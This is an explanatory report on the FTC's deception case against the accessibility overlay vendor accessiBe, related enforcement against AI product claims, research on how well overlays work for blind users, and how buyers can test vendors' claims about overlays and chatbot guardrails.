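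The FTC wrote of "a number of instances" but did not publish the number of sites tested or the share that had each fault. Readers therefore cannot calculate a failure rate from the complaint or tell whether the sites were better with the overlay than without it. Measuring either would require a controlled test with planted faults. But accessiBe had promised that its product would make any website compliant, and one non-compliant site is enough to refute that. The same evidence would have been much weaker against a claim that accessWidget repairs many common errors.

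The complaint doesn't describe a separate test of the daily rescans. The FTC's case on that point seems to rest on faults that remained on sites running the software.

In paragraph 88, the most damaging in the complaint, the FTC alleged that accessiBe's own testers had examined customers' sites by hand and found errors on nearly all of them, in menus, carousels, tables, labels and image descriptions. The paragraph gives no dates or sample size, and accessiBe may have tested mostly sites whose owners had complained. Even so, if it had such results, accessiBe would have struggled to argue that it had good evidence for its claim about "any website".

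### The exclusions and the paid reviews

accessiBe disclosed some of the gaps in its own small print. Without additional paid services, accessWidget did not repair PDFs and other documents, audio, video, embedded content or certain image files. Each subscription also covered only one web domain. Many restaurants and shops send customers to another company's site to book or pay, and the overlay stopped working there unless that company also used accessWidget. The FTC alleged that accessiBe mentioned these limits, if at all, in its terms of service, blog posts and minor pages of its site, far from its promise of full compliance.

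The commissioners who voted for the complaint disagreed about how much this point proved. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, took no position on whether a site's owner must make other companies' domains accessible, but supported the deception charge because of the faults on customers' own domains. The exclusion matters to a buyer either way, because the buyer loses blind customers who cannot use the payment page, whichever company runs it.

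A small business that cannot test an overlay will probably search the web for reviews. In September 2020 it might have found one on Webdesigner Depot. The review told readers that their sites would be compliant after the first 48 hours. According to the FTC, accessiBe had paid $1,900 for the review and approved it before publication. Webdesigner Depot had also received accessWidget free for itself and three other sites, in exchange for more advertising. The review disclosed none of this at first. After readers objected, Webdesigner Depot added a line in small print at the end about its "partnership" with accessiBe.

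accessiBe paid $850 for a similar article on another design site, and it hired a marketing company to produce many more and push criticism further down Google's results. The FTC alleged that employees and others had warned the company that undisclosed payments were deceptive, and that in some cases accessiBe had itself asked reviewers to leave the disclosure out.

The buyer's web designer may not have been a neutral adviser either. accessiBe gave agencies a 20 percent discount that they could pass on to clients or keep as commission, worth $98 a year on the standard plan. Such commissions are common and legal. But accessiBe had put money into the search results, the trade press and the designer, which is where a buyer without expertise would look for a second opinion.

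### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of April 21, 2025 required accessiBe to pay $1 million, which the agency can use for refunds. accessiBe may not claim that an automated product can make any website WCAG-compliant, or keep it compliant as content changes, unless the company has "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The same condition applies to any other claim, stated or implied, about how well the product works.

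accessiBe must also tell customers, before they pay, that the product does not repair pages on other domains. For five years after it last makes a claim, it must keep the evidence behind that claim along with any tests or complaints that contradict it. The order lasts 20 years, and the FTC put the maximum civil penalty at $51,744 for each violation.

Under the order, accessiBe may keep selling accessWidget and does not have to improve it. The company also does not have to notify existing customers that their sites may not conform, so a dentist who bought the overlay in 2021 could still believe that the website is compliant.

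Critics thought the payment was too small. Adrian Roselli, an accessibility specialist who has campaigned against overlays for years, compared it with accessiBe's reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million. Roselli's *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* concludes that other vendors may treat such a sum as a cost of doing business. One million dollars would refund a year of the standard plan to about 2,000 customers, and accessiBe now advertises that more than 100,000 websites use its products. When a commenter asked for a larger payment, the FTC (2025) replied that the order provided "comprehensive relief overall". The restrictions on future advertising may well cost the company more than the payment did, since "compliant in 48 hours" was probably its best sales line.

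### A settlement is not a court finding

No judge or jury decided whether the FTC's allegations against accessiBe were true, and nobody cross-examined the testers, because the company settled. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. In the *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, accessiBe neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it gave up its right to findings of fact and court review. If the FTC later has to sue to collect the $1 million, the court will treat the facts alleged in the complaint as true, but they will not count as findings in lawsuits brought by anyone else.

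accessiBe strongly disputes the allegations. In accessiBe's *FTC Settlement Statement*, the company attributes them to outdated information from 2019 to 2022 and to flawed testing methods. It adds that the FTC never challenged its ability to make customers' sites comply with the ADA. A fuller version, accessiBe's *Our response to the FTC settlement*, reports that outside experts were unable to reproduce many of the errors.

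The point about the ADA is correct, because the FTC's charges concerned WCAG. But the same advertisements also promised ADA compliance, and the FTC did not endorse that promise by leaving it out of its charges. The experts' difficulty in reproducing errors is weaker evidence than it sounds, because websites and overlays both change, and an error from 2021 may well have disappeared by 2024. accessiBe did not name the experts or describe their tests, and the word "many" suggests that they did reproduce some errors. Neither statement addresses the allegation about the company's own testers.

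The FTC attached accessiBe's advertisements, so the documents show for certain what the company advertised. The test results are allegations from a party with access to the company's records. The specific examples make them credible, but how often accessWidget failed remains unknown.

### Four AI products with similar claims

Regulators have brought comparable cases against sellers of AI products. Two of the four products below sort material in a similar way to a chatbot guardrail, though none of the four is one.

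Workado sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98 percent accurate and, according to the Federal Register (2025), made that claim for all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing on general-purpose writing found an accuracy of 53 percent, about what a coin toss would achieve. The low accuracy was apparently a result of the training. Workado had said that it trained the tool on blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing effectively.

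The 98 percent figure may therefore have been roughly right for student essays. A guardrail can fail in the same way if its vendor tests it on English questions about bomb-making and a bank then uses it to screen Spanish questions about loans. The word "accurate" can also mislead, because a guardrail that blocked nothing would be right about 99 percent of the time in the earlier example of 10,000 acceptable messages and 100 harmful ones.

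The settlement prohibits Workado from making claims about effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. Unlike accessiBe, Workado also had to email eligible customers about the case. The FTC made the order final in August 2025.

Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. According to the FTC, the company advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labor costs by 70 percent compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If that means half of the students without weapons set off the scanner, a school of 1,000 would have to search nearly 500 of them every morning and would lose the savings on labor.

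Evolv might have been able to keep each of its promises at some setting of the machine, but probably not all of them at the same setting. A guardrail's threshold involves the same trade-off between detections and false alarms, so a vendor should report both rates from a single test at a single setting. The proposed settlement, which the FTC filed in federal court in November 2024, let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023 and barred Evolv from misrepresenting its test results. The company denied wrongdoing, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*.

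IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software for home security, advertised "zero gender or racial bias", one of the highest accuracy rates on the market, and training on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that it lacked evidence for the first two claims. IntelliVision had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people and used software to create variants of those images. Variants can help a system recognize faces in poor light or at odd angles, but they add no new people, so a group with few members in the original set still has few afterwards.

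"Zero" was a reckless claim in any case, because testing a limited number of faces can show that a difference between groups is small but not that it is absent. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that test results from NIST undermined the company's claims. The FTC's final order requires "competent and reliable testing" behind any future claim about accuracy or bias.

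### How much testing one number would need

The fourth company, Pieces Technologies, sells software that uses generative AI to summarize patients' records for hospital staff. Such software sometimes "hallucinates", meaning it confidently states something false. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. The Texas Attorney General investigated and concluded that the company's figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

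A buyer could have asked how anyone would establish the figure, whether or not it was right. If the rate is per summary and its true value is *p*, the chance of finding no severe error in *n* independent summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below *p*, a tester needs that chance to be at most 5 percent, so *n* must be at least about 3/*p*. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester must check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one clinician.

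If a company uses software to do most of the checking, the error rate it finds depends on how many errors the software misses. The rate also depends on whether the company counts errors per sentence or per word, and on who decides which errors are "severe". Leaving a penicillin allergy out of a summary might count as a mere omission under one definition and as a severe error under another.

Under the September 2024 settlement, Pieces must define any such metric it advertises and explain how it calculated the figure, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). Fox's *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* adds that Pieces can instead have an independent auditor substantiate the claim. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024) notes that the state imposed no civil penalty, though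 Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes the rate it gave was accurate.

The Texas remedy has one advantage over the FTC's standard formula. It makes the vendor disclose its own testing method, which at least lets buyers compare claims when experts have not agreed on a method. The FTC's "competent and reliable evidence" works well for WCAG, because accessibility testers largely agree on how to check a page. There is less agreement on how to test AI performance. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) expects that companies will need to provide information about a model's training and testing, but finds that the standards are still developing. Two honest laboratories could report very different detection rates for the same guardrail because they chose different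 attacks.

### What changed at the FTC in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has continued to pursue false claims about products under its current leadership. The accessiBe, Evolv and IntelliVision cases began under Chair Lina Khan, a Biden appointee. Under Ferguson, who became chair in January 2025, the commission voted 3–0 to make the accessiBe order final, and it brought the Workado case in the same month as that vote.

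The FTC changed course with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews from a few words of input. In 2024 the FTC charged Rytr with giving its users the means to deceive people, and a settlement banned the company from offering any service that generates reviews. Commissioners Ferguson and Holyoak dissented. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop those that "unduly burden AI innovation". The commission canceled the Rytr order that December. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the plan.

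The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* argues that the original complaint against Rytr never described a violation. Rytr's tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit, and the FTC had not alleged that anyone published a false review made with it. But the order also says that companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do should still be held accountable, and it cites the case against DoNotPay, which marketed an AI legal service as a "robot lawyer".

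According to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the FTC will probably be more reluctant to hold a toolmaker responsible for what its customers do. The law firm also notes that about half an hour after the Rytr decision, the agency announced warning letters to ten companies over its rule on fake reviews. In August 2026 the FTC completed settlements with Cox Media Group and two other firms, which paid $930,000 in total over allegations that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI "Active Listening" marketing service (FTC, 2026).

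For compliance products, the reversal probably protects a vendor that describes its guardrail honestly and sells it to a bank that then uses it for show. It gives less protection to vendors that issue badges. The Rytr order lists three situations in which a supplier can still be liable for its customers' deception, including when it gives sellers deceptive marketing material that they pass on to consumers. A badge reading "Certified safe AI" could fit that description if the vendor had tested nothing. This is an inference from the order's wording, but the FTC has acted against a badge issuer before, the privacy certifier TRUSTe.

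A newer FTC proposal could make guardrails themselves a legal question. The draft policy statement, published in July 2026, covers companies that "alter or steer" the outputs of AI models to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports the agency's warning that these companies risk deceiving consumers. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) explains that the concern is with changes a company does not disclose. A company that installs an output guardrail to satisfy a state law would be wise to tell its users, whatever happens to the draft.

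### Reading claims about guardrails

After a case like accessiBe's, vendors have a reason to choose softer wording. accessiBe's partner page now describes accessWidget as "supporting ADA compliance and WCAG conformance". This is more accurate than "compliant in 48 hours", since an overlay can offer only partial help. It is also much harder to test, because a product can "support" conformance by fixing one missing label on a site that still fails WCAG at Level AA. The buyer has to ask which criteria the product covers and which remain for someone else.

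Three invented claims for the bank's chatbot guardrail show how the same reading works for AI.

Suppose the first vendor advertises that its guardrail is "EU AI Act ready". The Act defines no such status for guardrails, whose vendors are mainly suppliers. The claim could still mean something useful, for example that the product keeps logs in the form required by the Act's record-keeping duty. In that case, the vendor should be able to name the article and show a sample log. The dates given for the Act's duties are a quick check on whether anyone maintains the vendor's page. If the page still lists August 2026 as the start of the duties for hiring tools, its author missed this year's amendment.

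The second vendor advertises that its product "blocks 99 percent of attacks". This resembles Workado's claim, and the buyer should ask where the attacks came from. If they came from a public list that the vendor also used to train the classifier, the figure mainly shows how well the classifier handles attacks it has already seen. The claim also omits the false-alarm rate.

The third vendor says its product "helps you comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework". This may well be true, but it is a weak claim, because these frameworks mostly describe processes and even a spreadsheet can help with those. It would be more useful for the vendor to list the standard's controls, match each feature to the control it supports, and leave blank the controls the product does nothing for, though a list with no blanks would be a reason to doubt it.

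Claims about guardrails are harder to disprove than claims about overlays. The false part of accessiBe's advertising was mostly the word "any", and a tester could disprove it with an hour on one customer's site. A claim about a guardrail is usually a rate, which a few failures do not disprove. A bank employee who gets one forbidden answer past a guardrail with a claimed detection rate of 99 percent has learned almost nothing about whether the claim is true. The vendor's own test data therefore matters more for guardrails than it did for overlays, and the missing details are more serious.

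### Questions to put to the vendor

A buyer can ask the same few questions about any claim. This table shows invented answers for a guardrail that keeps card numbers out of the bank chatbot's replies.

| Question | An answer that settles nothing | An answer the bank can use |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule? | "All major AI regulations" | The payment-card industry's rule on hiding card numbers |
| Which version? | "Always up to date" | The edition in force on the test date, with release 3.2 of the guardrail at a threshold of 0.8 |
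| Who tested it? | "Leading experts" | A named laboratory, which the vendor paid |
| On what? | "Millions of messages" | 4,000 replies with card numbers and 20,000 without, in English and Spanish |
| With what result? | "99 percent accurate" | It missed 12 of the 4,000 and wrongly blocked 40 of the 20,000 |
| What does it exclude? | "See our terms of service" | Images, voice calls and numbers split across several replies |

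The vendor's answers are useful even though some are unflattering, including that it paid the laboratory and that 12 card numbers got through. The bank can use them to work out a detection rate of 99.7 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent. It also knows that it needs another safeguard if customers can send photographs of their cards. The figures apply only to release 3.2, so the bank should ask for new ones when it upgrades.

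The accessiBe case suggests that the bank should also ask to see the tests that went badly. A salesperson may not know about them, so the request should be in writing, and the contract should require the vendor to report any later failed tests. The bank can also ask whether the vendor paid for any of the reviews it cites, and whether the consultant who recommended the product earns a commission. A guardrail vendor may have good reason not to publish the attacks that succeeded, since attackers would read the list too, but it can still show them to a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement.

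## Testing overlays with planted faults and disabled users

The FTC's complaint did not establish how often accessiBe's overlay failed. A planted-fault test can measure this. The tester builds a page with known faults, switches on the overlay and checks each fault again. The test shows what share of the faults the overlay repaired and whether it broke parts of the page that worked before.

Researchers have to ask disabled people whether they can use the repaired page, or watch them try, because a planted-fault test does not measure this.

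### Two websites built with faults

In *Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays*, Hartman and Gorichanaz (2025) built two websites with different layouts and various known accessibility errors, then added three AI-powered overlays. They tested the sites with automated checkers and by hand, using a keyboard and a screen reader. The automated tests indicated that the overlays had made the sites more accessible, but the manual tests showed that major errors remained. The overlays did best at adding alt text and correcting form fields, though even these repairs had substantial drawbacks.

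*Future Imperfect?* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2026), a longer paper, followed with tests on various devices and platforms. It describes the errors that the overlays corrected as moderate and simple to fix. Many severe errors remained, even on pages that an overlay reported as "100% compliant". An owner who sees that figure on a dashboard has little reason to check the page again.

Both papers describe two sites and three overlays, so they probably come from one project and should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Two sites with faults chosen by the researchers are not enough to show what share of faults an overlay repairs on a typical site. An overlay would repair a larger share on a site full of unlabeled photographs than on one full of custom-built menus. Hartman and Gorichanaz also conclude that overlays alone cannot remove legal risk, but that depends on the courts as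 well as on how well the software works.

### A copy of a festival's website

For a master's thesis, Kubesch, an accessibility engineer, bought several overlays and added them to a copy of a music festival's website, which had 26 violations of WCAG 2.1 at Levels A and AA (*Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*).

The overlays' automatic repairs made the site meet two success criteria it had failed. One overlay's heavy use of ARIA, code attributes that tell assistive technology what each element is, also made the site fail two others. That left 24 or 26 violations, depending on the overlay. Kubesch seems to have counted failed criteria, and WCAG 2.1 has 50 at these levels, so even the better result left the site failing nearly half.

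Kubesch did not press the overlays' buttons during this part of the study, so the count is a fair test of the software's automatic repairs but not of the toolbars.

Some of the changes made the page worse. Screen-reader users often skim a page by jumping from heading to heading. One overlay turned a bold mid-paragraph sentence, the PDF download links and the cookie banner text into headings. One participant said that a thousand headings would not help anyone get an overview.

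The alt text was mixed too. An overlay described a drawing of a human ear as "A close-up of a cat's face". It described another picture as "A group of people in a room". That was true, but it left out that they were all holding instruments, which was probably the main point of the picture on a music festival's site.

Other changes helped. One overlay put a black background behind text that some participants had been unable to read against a photograph. Another repair changed a link's announcement from "Download" to "This Link Opens An Image Download". Some participants found this clearer, while others disliked listening to a longer label.

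### Why a score can rise while the page stays unusable

Suppose a shop's page has 60 product photographs without alt text and a "Pay" button that works only with a mouse. An automated checker finds the missing descriptions but not the problem with the button. The overlay then writes 60 descriptions, and the checker's count falls to zero, even though ten of the descriptions are wrong and customers who use a keyboard instead of a mouse still cannot pay.

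The checker has worked as designed. A programmed rule can establish that an image has a description but not that the description is accurate, as The A11Y Project's *Should I use an accessibility overlay?* explains. *AccessGuru* (2025) says that checkers such as WAVE and axe apply such rules to one element at a time, so they find faults of syntax and layout but miss faults of meaning. A simple error count also gives a missing description the same weight as a broken payment button.

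An overlay's own score can be even less informative. If the software uses the same rules to find faults and to repair them, "100% compliant" may mean only that it has repaired the faults those rules can find. The A11Y Project, which opposes permanent overlays, alleges that some contain code that detects and interferes with outside checkers. It does not name the products, but the possibility is another reason to check by hand.

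Automated scores can also miss real improvements. *Systems for Scaling Accessibility Efforts in Large Computing Courses* (2025) reports that its automated tests could not reliably evaluate text over a background image. The black background on the festival's site was a repair to this kind of text, so it might not have changed the score.

The same staff still had good reason to use automated tests. They used axe-core, a free checker, to find and fix more than 1,000 issues on over 300 pages, with no false alarms. A low score is usually a reliable sign of problems, but a high score shows only that the page passed the checks the software can make.

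### How much software can check

Published figures for the share of accessibility problems that automated tools detect range from about a quarter to nearly nine-tenths. In January 2021 WebAIM, a US organization that trains people in web accessibility, asked practitioners for their estimates. The most common answer in its *Survey of Web Accessibility Practitioners #3 Results* was 20 to 30 percent, and fewer than one in five put the share at half or more. *CodeA11y* (2025) reports from earlier research that automated tools often detect less than half of WCAG violations and also raise false alarms. AudioEye tells customers that automation catches roughly 30 percent of issues, but elsewhere says that the best automated tools reliably detect about two-thirds.

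These figures are hard to compare because a percentage can refer to criteria or to individual faults. A checker that looked only for missing alt text and poor contrast would cover two of the 55 criteria at Levels A and AA of WCAG 2.2. Yet it would find nearly all the faults on a page with 50 photographs that lack alt text and one broken menu.

Planted faults give a firmer detection rate because the tester knows how many there are. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of LLM-Based Automation of Manual WCAG Compliance Testing*, Van de Hoef and colleagues cite one such experiment, published by Hinderks and colleagues in 2025. Lighthouse, Google's free page checker, found 24 percent of the planted violations. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, found 88 percent when the researchers gave it tailored instructions. In another experiment, a language model detected 87 percent of test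 cases for three criteria that require some understanding of content, such as whether a link's purpose is clear. A third group found that a model could spot faults in pages that change as the visitor uses them, but the model also reported faults that did not exist.

Current models are probably better still, and researchers are now giving them more of an auditor's work. *InterA11y* (2026) uses AI agents to look for errors in the interactive parts of a page, and *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) sets out a separate assessment for each of several WCAG criteria. The familiar 30 percent should probably be read as a figure for rule-based checkers, and critics of overlays who cite it as a permanent limit on automation are probably wrong.

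Better detection alone does not make an overlay effective. Software may detect that a menu does not work with a keyboard but be unable to fix it. A tool that uses the same model to write and grade a description may fail to catch its own mistakes. Even a checker that finds 88 percent of faults misses about one in eight, and a single missed fault can keep a page from conforming to WCAG.

WCAG itself has gaps. Power and colleagues found that WCAG 2.0 covered only about half of the problems that blind users encountered, according to *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (2026), which describes an attempt to build AI tools that repair pages for the visitor. A perfect checker for that version of the standard would have missed the other half.

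### What blind and low-vision users report

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara (2024), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays for Blind and Low Vision Users*, surveyed 47 people and interviewed 12 of them. More than half of the respondents had encountered accessiBe's overlay, and many had encountered AudioEye's and UserWay's. Of the 34 who rated the effectiveness of overlays, 3 called them very effective, 7 somewhat effective, 8 not very effective and 16 not at all effective.

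Twenty of the 47 had stopped using websites with overlays, though this figure may include people who only visited less often. The count comes from Shinohara's summary in *Alumni Spotlight* (2024), published by CREATE, an accessibility research center at the University of Washington. The most common reason was that the site had become less accessible after the overlay was added. Others left because of slow, buggy pages or disruptive prompts.

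The researchers also compared how often respondents visited sites before and after the overlays arrived, and reported a statistically significant drop (Z = 1.9, p = 0.028). This result is weaker than it looks. The p-value matches a one-sided test, which can detect only a decrease. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. The reported effect size, r = 0.6, also suggests a very small group, with n about 10 if the researchers used the common formula r = Z/√n. Respondents would also have had to remember how often they used to visit.

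The evidence on screen readers is more convincing. Fifty-one percent of respondents had encountered an overlay whose built-in screen reader conflicted with their own. Interviewees described hearing several voices at once and losing the keyboard shortcuts they use to move around a page. Some of the affected sites belonged to utility companies, which customers cannot easily avoid.

Even more respondents reported a wrong reading order (64 percent) or badly labeled form fields (62 percent), but the overlay may not have caused these faults. Owners tend to install overlays on sites that already have problems, and several interviewees took an overlay as a sign that the site was probably inaccessible. A clash between two screen readers must have begun with the overlay, because the overlay added one of them.

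Some participants benefited from small adjustments, such as larger type or stronger contrast, and some saw potential in a tool that could update many pages at once. *Unpacking the Web Accessibility Survey Results* adds that some users appreciate reading lines, which help them keep their place in a text. But participants also understood why companies bought overlays, and one told Makati and colleagues that "the disabled person is absolutely not the customer."

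### Visitors who never noticed the overlay

Kubesch also had 21 people with permanent visual impairments use websites with overlays. More than a third never noticed an overlay. A participant with low vision saw a button with a stick figure but did not know what it was for. On a German site, one overlay's prompt for screen-reader users to switch modes was in English.

Participants who never noticed an overlay rated the sites' usability highest. Ratings were lower among those who noticed one, lower still among those who opened it, and lowest among those who activated its functions. Many found the menus overwhelming. Some overlays offered ready-made profiles, and participants were unsure whether to pick "blind" or "visually impaired".

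The overlay's confusing menus may well have made the site worse, but the participants decided for themselves how much to use the overlay, and somebody who is struggling with a site has more reason to open a help menu. A researcher could separate the two explanations by randomly assigning people to the site with or without the overlay. The thesis's conclusion, quoted in *¿Las capas de accesibilidad sirven para algo?* (2024), mentions a slight improvement among users who were unaware of the overlay, so automatic repairs may help a little when the toolbar doesn't interfere.

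At the end, Kubesch asked the participants how they would like to browse in future. Eleven wanted to keep using their own devices and settings, and six wanted to add an overlay. One of the six could imagine using an overlay on a hotel's computer, where it would be "better than nothing". Another participant wanted to use only overlays, despite never having noticed one during the study. Kubesch suspects that this optimism reflects a desire for access more than the quality of the products, and warns that volunteers in accessibility research tend to give favorable answers.

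### How much weight the surveys can bear

In WebAIM's survey of practitioners, 466 of the 676 who answered a question about overlays (69 percent) rated them not very effective or not at all effective. The share was 72 percent among respondents with disabilities, which implies about 68 percent among the rest, so the two groups differed only slightly. Only 2.4 percent of respondents with disabilities rated overlays very effective.

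Houle's *Study Reveals* reports a smaller survey on whether overlays cause harm, with answers from 42 blind or partially blind people collected through the newsletter of the American Council of the Blind. Thirty called overlays harmful, 11 saw no effect or mixed effects, and 1 found them helpful.

| Respondents | Favorable | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|
| 34 blind and low-vision users (Makati and colleagues) | 29% | 71% |
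| Practitioners with disabilities (WebAIM) | 28% | 72% |
| Other practitioners (WebAIM, estimated from its totals) | 32% | 68% |
| 42 blind and partially blind people (Houle) | 2% | 71% |

The figures in the last column agree partly by coincidence, because "not effective" and "harmful" are different complaints. The samples are also small or self-selected. Even a random sample of 34 people would only place the true share of unfavorable ratings between about 54 and 83 percent, and none of these samples was random. Makati and colleagues recruited through disability organizations, including the National Federation of the Blind, which had already broken publicly with accessiBe. Houle's agency sells accessible web design. Many of the practitioners in WebAIM's sample are paid for the work that overlays are supposed to replace.

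People who dislike overlays may also be more likely to answer a survey about them, and visitors who never noticed an overlay cannot rate one. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the average visitor's experience. They are better evidence that a serious problem exists, because a blind customer whose screen reader stops working on a utility company's site is harmed even if other customers notice nothing.

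Nearly all participants in the user studies had visual impairments. Overlay toolbars also offer settings for people with dyslexia, epilepsy or attention difficulties, many of whom use no assistive technology that an overlay could disrupt. These people might benefit more than blind users do, but surveys of blind people cannot show whether they do. WebAIM's disabled respondents may have had any disability, but they were accessibility professionals rather than typical website visitors.

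The products also keep changing. WebAIM's survey is nearly six years old, and a current AI model would be unlikely to mistake an ear for a cat. Hartman and Gorichanaz tested newer AI overlays and still found severe errors, so better image recognition had evidently not solved the harder problems. Their results could also become outdated, so buyers should look for tests of the version on sale.

### The case for partial help

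Few companies in this market now defend the overlay as a complete solution. AudioEye, which uses automated fixes itself, answers "No" to the question of whether overlays work, because overlays cannot verify that a repair works for someone using assistive technology. The more serious argument for overlays is that partial help is better than none.

The main support for automatic repair is the size of the problem. AudioEye's *Overlays and Accessibility* reports about 252,000 new websites a day, far more than experts could repair by hand. Paciello and Whatley (2026), in *AI for Accessibility and Scale*, another AudioEye presentation, cite a 2025 survey in which 94.8 percent of homepages had detectable WCAG failures, with an average of 51 errors each. According to *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair*, the same six categories account for 96 percent of detected failures, and three of them concern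 visual presentation, which software can often change through a page's style rules. Automatic repair of such faults would help many people. But the 96 percent covers only failures that a checker detected, so it leaves out faults like the unusable "Pay" button.

Silktide's *Why Overlays Aren’t the Accessibility Silver Bullet They Claim to Be* acknowledges that some organizations cannot change their site's code, and that others use overlays in good faith while they wait for proper repairs. UsableNet, a competitor of the overlay vendors, concedes that overlays can work for simple, informational websites. For example, a village hall's page with opening hours and three photographs has little that an overlay could fail to repair, although its owner could probably fix it by hand in an afternoon.

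Professional auditors have long used temporary scripts, which the A11Y Project accepts as a way to patch specific, critical faults. The auditor and the site's owner usually agree on when to remove the script, and the owner's developers get training to avoid repeating the mistake. A permanent overlay normally comes without an end date or training.

An overlay that labels a few form fields helps if the site's owner would otherwise have done nothing, but it may leave visitors worse off if the owner would have hired a developer. AudioEye itself warns that a tool left to run quietly in the background can create "a false sense of compliance". An overlay may also help one visitor by enlarging text while its screen reader interrupts another visitor's. Kubesch argues that vendors should not improve some users' experience by making it worse for others. A vendor could avoid part of this conflict by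 keeping the toolbar silent until a visitor opens it.

Another approach is to help the visitor without changing the page. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) presents AskEase, an assistant that gives screen-reader users step-by-step guidance. This avoids competing with the screen reader, but the visitor still has to work around any faults the owner hasn't fixed.

### Overlays combined with human repair

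Many vendors now sell automated fixes together with expert work. In *Accessibility Overlays vs. Full Accessibility Platforms*, Jensen (2026) argues on AudioEye's behalf that automation can handle a limited set of faults while experts test the rest. The studies by Kubesch and by Hartman and Gorichanaz do not contradict this, because both tested what overlays do without expert help.

A buyer would need to know what an overlay adds to repairs made by experts. A fair test would compare three copies of the same site: one with only the overlay, one that experts had repaired by hand, and one with both. If the second and third copies performed equally well, the buyer could pay for the experts and skip the overlay. Repairs to the source code also remain in place when an overlay subscription ends.

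The overlay could still be useful between audits. When an employee uploads a photograph without a description, the software can supply one within seconds, while an expert may not check the site for months. Whether that is worth the subscription depends on how often the descriptions are right and whether anyone reviews them later.

### A test that a site's owner can run

An online shop can test an overlay itself by copying its checkout page and planting 20 faults in the copy, ten that an automated checker finds and ten that only a person would notice, such as an error message that a screen reader never announces. The copy should also include correct features that an overlay might spoil, such as a decorative image with empty alt text and a bold sentence that is not a heading.

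The shop then tests the page with the overlay off and on. A developer can do part of this using only the keyboard. The shop should also pay several screen-reader users to try to buy something, some starting with the overlay on and others with it off, so that practice does not favor either version. *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025) describes a larger comparison, in which 15 screen-reader users tried three versions of a shopping site in sessions of up to 90 minutes.

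These invented results show what the shop might learn:

| Measure | Overlay off | Overlay on |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults that an automated checker finds | 10 | 1 |
| Planted faults that only a person finds | 10 | 8 |
| New faults | 0 | 3 |
| Screen-reader users who complete a purchase, out of 6 | 2 | 2 |

The automated checker would report a 90 percent improvement, but the total number of faults on the page fell from 20 to 12, and no additional customer managed to buy anything. The shop might reasonably keep the overlay for a month while a developer repairs the checkout, but it should not display an "accessible" badge during that time. Because six people are too few to detect a small benefit, the shop should also record where each person got stuck so the developer knows what to fix first.

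The shop should not give the vendor the list of 20 planted faults before the test, because the vendor could fix only those and leave the rest of the site unchanged. A bank can also plant faults to test a chatbot's guardrail, but it must allow for users who try to get past the guardrail.

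## Testing an AI guardrail before relying on it

Testing a guardrail means counting the harmful messages it lets through and the acceptable ones it stops. Staff can write the harmful messages, but the acceptable ones should come from the buyer's customers, because acceptable messages make up nearly all of the traffic and vary widely between companies.

### Choosing which harms to test

The bank with the customer-service chatbot should base its tests on its list of legal duties. If it starts from the vendor's categories, it will probably spend its time testing for hate speech and violence, which rarely come up when customers ask about mortgages.

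For each duty, someone at the bank writes down what a breach would look like in a conversation. A breach of the payment-card rules would be a reply containing a full card number, and a breach of data protection law could be a reply that gives one customer another's address. Staff can write hundreds of examples of both, and a guardrail has a fair chance of catching them because the breach is visible in a single message.

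Other duties are harder to turn into test messages. A reply that understates an overdraft fee may break consumer law, but only someone who knows the fee will notice. If the chatbot tends to steer older customers away from the best savings accounts, each reply still looks normal on its own. The bank needs separate tests for these harms, and its report on the guardrail should list them as untested so that nobody assumes a good result covers them.

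### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests a year, of which 1,000, or 0.1 percent, are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable ones. It therefore catches 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable requests. Only about 9 percent of its 10,940 flags are correct, even though a vendor could advertise both rates as excellent.

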